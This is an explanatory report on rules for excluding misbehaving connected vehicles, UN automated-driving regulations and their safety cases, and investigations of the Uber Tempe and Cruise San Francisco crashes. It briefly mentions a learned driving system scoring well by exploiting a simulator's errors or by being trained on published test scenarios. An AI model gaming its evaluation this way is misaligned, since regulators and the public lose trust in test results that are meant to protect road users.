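This evidence package is also the explanation for the simple checks. Anyone who has the two messages behind the 80-metre jump can redo the subtraction without knowing anything about the reporting car's software. The Queensland photographs work the same way.

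The evidence is weaker when it depends on the reporter. In a class 4 report, the accused car's signature proves what position it claimed, but the contradicting radar reading comes from the reporting car, whose radar may be faulty. In a class 5 report, two cars claim the same spot, and the messages alone may not show which is wrong. ETSI's example of a full system therefore includes an investigation into who was at fault and an optional check of the reporter's reliability.

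A learned detector's findings would be harder to explain. ETSI expects that future detectors may use machine learning, with a much larger set of inputs and several findings at once. The report could still include the messages, but a reviewer might see nothing wrong with them, and rerunning the model would require all of its inputs and the exact version used. An authority could avoid this problem by treating the detector's flag as a reason to investigate, and withdrawing certificates only when a check that people can repeat confirms it.

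ETSI's detailed report formats cover position messages and hazard warnings, but not signal timing. This is a significant gap for road authorities because a roadside unit that broadcasts a false green could endanger everyone approaching the junction.

### From a flag to exclusion

5GAA lists the possible responses, from doing nothing to withdrawing all of a vehicle's certificates.

| Response | Effect | How the vehicle returns |
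|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Receiving cars filter out the bad messages | No action needed |
| Update or repair | The manufacturer or a garage fixes the fault | No exclusion |
| Pause new certificates | The car can broadcast until its current ones run out | The authority resumes issuing them |
| Revoke some certificates | Receivers reject messages signed with those | The car gets new certificates |
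| Revoke all certificates | Receivers reject everything the car sends | The authority sets up a new series, which takes far more work |
| Withhold activation codes | The car can't unlock the certificates it already holds | The authority supplies the code, at little cost |

Revocation requires every receiving car to download the list of revoked certificates and check messages against it. 5GAA warns that a list with millions of entries could slow down even the best-equipped vehicles. Activation codes avoid this, but cars must then fetch codes regularly even when nobody is excluded.

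When 5GAA published its paper in May 2024, the systems being deployed had no agreed conditions for choosing among these responses, and 5GAA warned that the results could seem unfair. It suggested rating each case by its impact, how hard it is to detect and how far it has spread. In its illustrative ratings, a fault that injures people but stays local rates only "medium", even if it is difficult to detect. A fault with almost no impact gets the same rating if it is widespread, persistent and at least moderately hard to detect. An authority that adopted these ratings would need to decide whether injuries should count for more.

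### What a wrongly excluded driver can do

An excluded car can still drive, but other vehicles ignore its messages, so the cars behind get no radio warning from it when it brakes hard. The driver may not notice the exclusion, and an unjustified exclusion makes the road slightly more dangerous for the driver and everyone nearby. An automated car that depended on others acting on its messages would need a fallback, which its safety case under the UN regulation on automated driving would presumably have to cover.

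Neither ETSI nor 5GAA describes a notice to the driver or a right of appeal. Notice is difficult because ETSI's privacy rules require that the authority be unable to link a car's short-term certificates to its long-term identity. The manufacturer or the operator of the device would probably have to tell the driver, since ETSI assigns them the server that carries out repairs and other remedies.

5GAA describes four ways a suspension can end: it expires, the car passes a remote software check, the car passes a technician's inspection, or parts are replaced and then checked. All four deal with whether the car works now, not whether the accusation was right. Suppose outdated maps in other people's cars show a building where there is now a road. An honest driver who uses that road could pass an inspection and be reported again the next day. Only a review of the original evidence would reveal that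 the maps were wrong.

The evidence for such a review is already in a report that the reporting car normally encrypts so that only the authority can read it. The authority could send the manufacturer of the driver's car the messages that car sent, the name of the failed check and the map data behind it, without revealing who made the report. A mechanic could read this information, and providing it would cost little. In the EU, the driver probably could not demand it under the AI Act, because Article 86 excludes AI used in managing road traffic, and a simple plausibility rule may not count as AI.

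### Deployment in 2026

The United States and Europe are still building the infrastructure for connected vehicles. In *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*, a July article for South Korea's Electronic Times, 정 (2026) described them and China as preparing it step by step, and South Korea's programme as stalled.

The rules for handling false messages are also incomplete. Europe's 2018 certificate policy requires certification authorities to monitor for misbehaviour but left the reporting requirements to a later release, and ETSI's January 2026 specification still describes them as deferred. Europe therefore has a detailed format for reporting a vehicle but has not settled when to exclude one. The ETSI specification also includes a format for reports about US basic safety messages, so European and US authorities could examine similar evidence, but the shared format does not require them to respond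 in the same way.

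## The UN regulation on automated driving and its safety case

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments write common vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. Both require the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough, and neither sets a numerical pass mark.

### Two regulations under two treaties

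UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly approve a vehicle design before it goes on sale, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. Each country accepts the others' approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each member should start a process to adopt some or all of the text and tell the Forum in writing if it finds that it can't.

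No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an estimate of about a month for the regulation to take effect.

Both regulations start at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which is unrelated to EASA's levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4 it needs no one to take over within its operational design domain. The Forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they still apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

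A weakness of mutual recognition is that a country could have driverless cars on its roads although none of its officials could assess their safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on a website that summarises the Forum's papers, reports that Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence cover authorities that only accept foreign approvals. The British delegate answered that they cover only the authority that grants the approval.

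### What a manufacturer must show

The UN regulation requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and to be free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft, quotes further requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that nobody has defined a competent and careful driver and that no driver can promise never to cause a collision.

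The manufacturer must run a safety management system, an externally auditable set of documented processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risks. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the auditing authority should check that the safety policy sets out principles, a governance structure and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. An auditor can easily confirm that such a policy exists, but would find it much harder to learn whether an engineer could delay a release over a safety concern. The industry association complains that the draft did not specify the auditors' qualifications or how often they should visit.

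Test evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover many more dangerous situations than a track can, so the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. The draft even covered the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools, which the industry association calls too prescriptive. Some scrutiny is justified because a system can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors, as the Bluebird team feared its air traffic agents might. Each country decides whether its authorities also run their own confirmatory tests.

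The safety case describes the system and its operational design domain, identifies hazards, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Under the draft, an independent reviewer examines it. Then either the approving authority (under No. 185) or a body the country designates (under No. 26) assesses it.

After launch, the manufacturer must carry out in-service monitoring, collecting safety data from vehicles in use and reporting them to the authorities. It must report critical events quickly and wider trends periodically. The industry association fears that a threshold based on "medical attention" would include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants manufacturers to report miles driven as well, since crash counts mean little without them.

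Each vehicle also needs a data storage system that records what the automated driving system did. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment that set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The Forum's working party adopted a revised version in May. Under the draft, the manufacturer must supply the data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret them.

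Of the four audiences for an explanation, these rules serve the investigator and the approving authority best. The user gets feedback, such as whether the system has switched on. The published summaries mention no explanation for a person the car hits.

### Learned software that changes after approval

The regulations are technology-neutral, and the published summaries list no requirement specific to machine learning. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the Forum study "end-to-end" driving, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to steer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan warned that engineers can see little of how such a model decides, may fail to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. An investigator with the recorded data would know what the car detected and did, but perhaps not why. Japan raised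 the possibility of special requirements for these systems, which suggests that No. 185 has none.

Other UN texts deal with software changes. The Forum's 2024 paper on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A stricter, more recent working text assumes that a regulated safety system never learns in the field, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again, have reassessed, and release as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, the existing rule on vehicle software updates.

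The EU AI Act is more permissive than the UN regulation, since it allows a system to keep learning after release if the provider planned and documented the changes. For a car, the stricter rule seems right, because one bad update could reach every vehicle in a fleet overnight. But it is expensive for a company that retrains every few weeks, so manufacturers will press for a lighter procedure. The Netherlands has already proposed an audited "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and changes, which would avoid the need to approve each model update again. An approving authority would rely more on the manufacturer's process than on its own examination of the new model. In December 2026, the Forum was still drafting a separate text on managing AI risks in vehicles.

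### A safety case for one pedestrian

The following example uses invented numbers. A manufacturer wants approval for a driverless car to drive on unlit country roads at up to 80 km/h, in dry or wet weather. One part of its safety case concerns people walking in the road at night.

- **Claim:** the car stops for any pedestrian who is in its lane and in view from at least 80 metres away.
- **Sub-claim 1:** it detects the pedestrian at 80 metres or more. *Evidence:* 600 night runs on a track with dummies of different sizes in light and dark clothes, and 200,000 simulated encounters, all successful.
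- **Sub-claim 2:** the simulator is credible. *Evidence:* engineers repeated 300 of the track runs in simulation, and the detection distances matched to within 5%.
- **Sub-claim 3:** after detection, the car stops within 80 metres. *Evidence:* braking tests on wet and dry asphalt.
- **Sub-claim 4:** if a sensor fails or gets dirty, the car notices and stops in a safe place. *Evidence:* 200 tests in which engineers covered or disconnected sensors.

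The stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, a car at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) needs 11.1 + 49.4 = 60.5 metres. The argument therefore seems to hold with almost 20 metres to spare. The 600 perfect runs also limit the rate of late detections to about 0.5% with 95% confidence, provided that the runs resemble real encounters.

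A reviewer then notices that all the dummies wore dry clothes. At night the car relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and wet black cloth returns a weaker signal. The simulator can't resolve this doubt because its reflectance data also came from dry cloth. At this stage the doubt is an undercutting defeater, since it shows only that the evidence does not cover rain.

Engineers soak the dummies and run 40 more tests. In the worst case, the car detects a wet black coat only 45 metres away, which turns the doubt into a rebutting defeater. From that distance at 80 km/h, the car would travel 11 metres before braking and hit the person at about 45 km/h.

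The manufacturer caps the speed at 60 km/h whenever the road is dark and wet. It does not ban the car from unlit roads on wet nights, because a car already on such a road when rain begins would then have to stop somewhere. The cap reduces the stopping distance to 8.3 + 27.8 = 36.1 metres. In 600 new runs with soaked dark clothing, the shortest detection distance is 42 metres, so the claim holds again. The cap depends on a wet road surface rather than falling rain, because a pedestrian's coat stays wet after a shower ends. The manufacturer also corrects the simulator and adds a monitoring rule that engineers review every case on the road where the car first detects a pedestrian at less than 50 metres.

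A human driver with dipped headlights might well hit the same person at 80 km/h. Whether the original car met the standard depends on whether a "competent and careful" driver would have slowed down, and the regulation leaves that judgement to the assessor.

A full case would contain much more. It would have to cover a person who steps out from behind a parked van, whom the claim excludes, and needless braking, which can cause a crash from behind. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a set of standard argument patterns for learned components, which could expand sub-claim 1 into arguments about the detector's whole development. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments about the product from arguments about the development process, compliance with standards and laws,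 the context, and the soundness of the reasoning. The pedestrian example is almost entirely about the product. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the motor industry body MISRA, extends the argument to maintenance and scrapping, so a full case would also have to deal with a lidar that a garage refitted at the wrong angle.

### Why regulators chose an argument over a pass mark

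A pass mark is easy to understand, and a manufacturer can't argue its way past it. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test is feasible for a single function. The Forum's group on emergency braking has made night tests with pedestrians a priority for rules due in 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's November 2026 minutes.

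The whole task of driving is hard to test. A published list of scenarios covers only a small part of what happens on roads, and a manufacturer could train a learned system on that list until it passed, just as a forecasting model can learn the traffic counts used to check it. A regulation could instead require a fleet to have no more deaths per mile than human drivers, but showing this would take an enormous amount of driving.

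If deaths occur independently at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5% for a fleet that is exactly as bad as they are. So

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* = 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The rate of 1.09 is an older US average for human drivers. The calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

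That distance assumes no deaths. A single death, even one that was the other driver's fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The regulation's benchmark is also harder to match than the average, which includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. If careful drivers cause deaths at half the average rate, the distance required with no deaths doubles to 550 million miles. Waymo's driverless fleet has now driven roughly the original 275 million miles, but a new company starts from zero, and so, strictly speaking, does each retrained version of the software. Only an approved fleet could collect this evidence, so a regulator could not obtain it before approval.

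Less serious events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs among the October papers, used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test warning measures. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such measures can support a safety case, but the case still needs an argument that fewer close calls will mean fewer deaths.

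Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the Forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Later drafting went further in the same direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance on how much testing is "sufficient" for the fallback response, which is what the car does when it can't carry on driving. The revised text dropped references to statistical sample sizes, and manufacturers are expected to justify which scenarios they chose and how many.

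A statistical rule can't prove a whole driving system safe, but it works well for narrow claims, as with the 600 track runs. Without one, each authority will form its own view of how much evidence is enough. The guidance may also come late, since the Forum is due to consider adopting it in March 2027, about six weeks after No. 185 is likely to take effect. Britain has also listed requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

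### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it already assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open, and the safety case missed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a hot pipe.

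Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe, and that they tend to overlook or explain away the rest. In a hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could kill someone. She also noted that most writing about safety cases offered opinions on how to prepare them but no data on whether they work.

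Her criticism applies strongly to cars. By the time a manufacturer writes the final case, it has spent years and a lot of money on the system and has often announced a launch date, so it is not neutral about the conclusion. In the pedestrian example, an author who wanted to finish quickly could have stopped after the 600 dry runs and reported them accurately, even though the claim they supported was false.

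Supporters of safety cases usually answer by proposing independent assessment. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without it, safety cases risk becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". The UN draft required a review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that it didn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The association would like companies to be able to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation. It also doubts that any government currently has the technical capacity to assess these cases in the depth the draft expected. If true, this is a stronger objection to the scheme as a whole than to independent review.

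The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading the reports properly. Besides independence, reviewers need enough time and skill, and a reason to care about finding faults. A firm that depends on manufacturers for its next contract may lack that reason.

A more direct reply to Leveson is to make the search for defeaters, meaning reasons the safety case might be wrong, part of writing the case. The people writing the case, and preferably a separate team, record each defeater they find and either resolve it or state that it remains open. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method that treats this search as essential. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into types, which reviewers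 can work through. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers cars that follow spoken or written instructions, goes some way towards Leveson's own approach. It builds the safety case from an earlier hazard analysis, so the argument has to address a list of hazards. It also uses an algorithm to assemble the case from ready-made patterns, which could make it easier to produce a tidy document without much thought.

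The search for defeaters can also become a formality, in which a team lists weak doubts that it can easily answer. A regulator can check for this by looking for failed tests and design changes in the case. If it records neither, as with the pedestrian case before the reviewer read it, the team probably did not look very hard. In-service monitoring also helps because driving on real roads raises doubts that nobody in the company thought of, but someone may already have been injured by the time a defeater is found this way.

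None of this supplies the data that Leveson asked for. Safety cases may work well for automated vehicles, but so far the main reason to use them is that the alternatives are worse.

### Related standards and national rules

Several other documents tell manufacturers how to build the evidence or add requirements to it.

| Document | Legal force | Relation to the UN regulations |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary US standard, first published in 2020 | Lists topics that an autonomous vehicle's safety case should address |
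| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary international specification, 2024 | Covers the safety of AI components, including their data and training |
| GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory in China | Covers the core of No. 26 and adds more detailed requirements |
| NHTSA's planned guidance | Voluntary in the US | Possible chapters include safety cases and safety management systems |

UL 4600 resembles the UN approach most closely, since it also sets no pass mark for driving. Its long lists of topics help guard against the fault that Leveson described, because an author has to explain why an awkward topic does not apply instead of leaving it out. ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills the gap on machine learning in No. 185. It adapts to AI both ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers harm without a fault. A manufacturer could use it to argue that the pedestrian detector's training images included enough people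 in wet, dark clothes. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes another international document, which gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The document exempts systems already in use or under development when it came out, which probably excludes many of the first systems submitted for approval.

China has combined the safety case with fixed tests. Its industry ministry says the national standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's mix of simulation, track and road testing (刘, 2026, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard also strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse. If a Level 3 car's user fails to take over, the standard requires the car to try to stop at the roadside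 without blocking traffic. The car may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the system stays off until someone restarts the car. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Fixed scenarios give Chinese regulators a minimum that manufacturers must meet whatever their safety argument, and make approvals easier to compare. However, manufacturers may concentrate on the published tests. Because the standard also keeps the broader requirements, it seems better designed than one that relies on tests or a safety argument alone, though this will depend on how seriously officials read the argument once a car has passed the tests.

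In the United States, a safety case is likely to remain voluntary for some time. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says NHTSA has no legal power to approve a safety case before launch. The Alliance would accept a requirement to document a safety case, which NHTSA could audit, but it worries that injured people's lawyers would obtain the documents and use a company's own list of hazards against it. That worry is understandable, and the risk of disclosure would also give people writing safety cases a reason to record fewer doubts. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

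NHTSA last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017. Its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will replace that guidance, releasing the draft one chapter at a time. Possible chapters include the safety case, testing methods, remote assistance and data reporting. The agency opened the consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. The AAMVA, which represents the motor vehicle administrators who register vehicles and license drivers in the US and Canada, supports the safety case but says that strong monitoring after deployment must accompany it. It also asks for a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones, roadworks and temporary restrictions, which a safety case written before launch can't list.

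## Investigations of crashes and road incidents involving driverless cars

A manufacturer writes its safety case before launch. If one of its cars later hits somebody or breaks a traffic law, investigators can work out which part of the safety case was wrong, but only if they get reliable data. In the United States, Uber's fatal 2018 crash left an almost complete record. Cruise had a similar record of its 2023 crash but gave regulators an incomplete account. Waymo's cars rarely injure anyone, but they have repeatedly made the same few mistakes.

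### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events to within fractions of a second. The NTSB is an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements.

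The software sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from the class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also did not assume that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movement of an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

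| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
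| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, so four seconds of positions would have shown her heading into the car's lane, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected her and 39 mph when it hit her, and most of that reduction came from slowing for a planned right turn.

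Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her. It would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

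A rough calculation shows what was at stake. At 1.2 seconds, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at *a* from speed *v* over a distance *d* has a remaining speed of

√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

With *a* at 7 m/s², this is 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. Police found that this car could brake at about 9 m/s² on this road, just enough to stop it. Both results assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, but Uber's design also limited how sharply braking could increase. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped much less than calculated here.

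The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake unit could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with the factory system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track with the same model of car, which either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

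### What the recordings could and couldn't show

The investigators had the log from Uber's driving system, which recorded each classification and planned action, and data from Volvo's separate control units. The two sources agreed on the car's movements, which provided a check on Uber's log.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. Police obtained records from video services showing that her phone had streamed a television programme for the whole trip. Video from a camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

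On its own, the video of the road misleadingly suggests that nobody could have reacted in time, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video showed. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

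Uber's design also made the reconstruction easier because its software classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate steps, and logged the result of each. An end-to-end driving model may have no such steps to record.

### What the safety board blamed besides the software

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety practices, Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which drugs may have affected.

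The findings about Uber are the most useful to other companies. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. Five months before the crash, the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could have caught operators using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had never been reprimanded and had received a bonus for her performance.

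People become worse at noticing failures when an automated system rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route of the fatal March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and that crash, they were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. A manager who relied on that record would have had little reason to worry about pedestrians.

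Arizona had no process for reviewing applications to test automated vehicles. The governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash.

The board recommended that Arizona set up an application process, that Uber complete a safety management system, and that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments and then evaluate them. The board cannot enforce its recommendations. US law requires the transport department to respond to them within 90 days, but not to accept them. NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days. More than six years later, the guidance it is preparing is still voluntary. Uber expected to finish its safety management system by 2024, but sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020.

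The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The outcome seems lopsided, since the board traced her distraction partly to Uber's decisions. But investigators who had to prove a crime would probably have spent less time on staffing and radar frequencies.

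### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco junction against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped, then drove forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to a summary by Cruise, Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map data. The car also failed to detect that someone was underneath it.

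Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road. Here the software should have confirmed that nobody was under the car before moving it, but it did not. A safety case that covered only the collision would have missed this hazard, which came from the car's behaviour afterwards.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what it had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, reconstructs the days after the crash in detail.

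| When | What Cruise knew | What it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 12:53 am | It had a short video that ended before the dragging | A press statement left the dragging out |
| 3:45 am | An engineer told colleagues about the dragging in an internal chat | Nothing |
| 6:28 am | Staff received the full 45-second video | Nothing new to the press |
| Later that morning | More than 100 employees knew | In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), nobody mentioned the dragging |
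| 2:37 pm | As above | The one-day crash report to NHTSA left it out |
| 10 October | As above | The ten-day report announced "no updates" |
| 3 November | As above | An updated report to NHTSA described it |

Cruise staff planned to play the full video at the meetings and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it. At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter also paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy that afternoon, but the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

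The written reports were wrong for a more ordinary reason. Cruise left them to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. Before writing the second, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. No lawyer appears to have reviewed the second report.

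NHTSA's form asked for a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise employees nonetheless argued that it covered only the collision.

The investigations differ on Cruise's intent. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an attempt to mislead regulators, and noted that Cruise had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport agencies on 3 October. Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, under an agreement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

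Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview any regulators, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. Whatever their intent, Cruise's leaders were so concerned with correcting early news stories, which had wrongly blamed its car for the first impact, that they gave little thought to what the public still didn't know.

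### The penalties

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

The commission fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). SFist (2024) reports that the city's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the report Cruise had paid for. SFist also puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million, nearly four times the fines combined.

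The suspension came only 22 days after the crash and hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide, recalled its cars and lost its chief executive. In December 2024, General Motors ended its robotaxi business.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report its mileage by postal area, its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise also had to state which results would make it reduce its operations. These duties are close to the in-service monitoring that the new UN regulation will require of every manufacturer, but NHTSA imposed them as part of a penalty. General Motors abandoned the service less than three months later.

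A regulator can't rely on raw recordings for disclosure, since officials may miss the crucial seconds even when the connection is good. The company should state in writing everything the car did until it finally stopped, and someone who has watched the full recording should sign the statement. This would have taken a Cruise engineer perhaps an hour.

### School buses and dark traffic signals

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. It has had no scandal like Cruise's, but its cars have repeatedly broken a rule that protects children.

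Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and late November. Five came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software.

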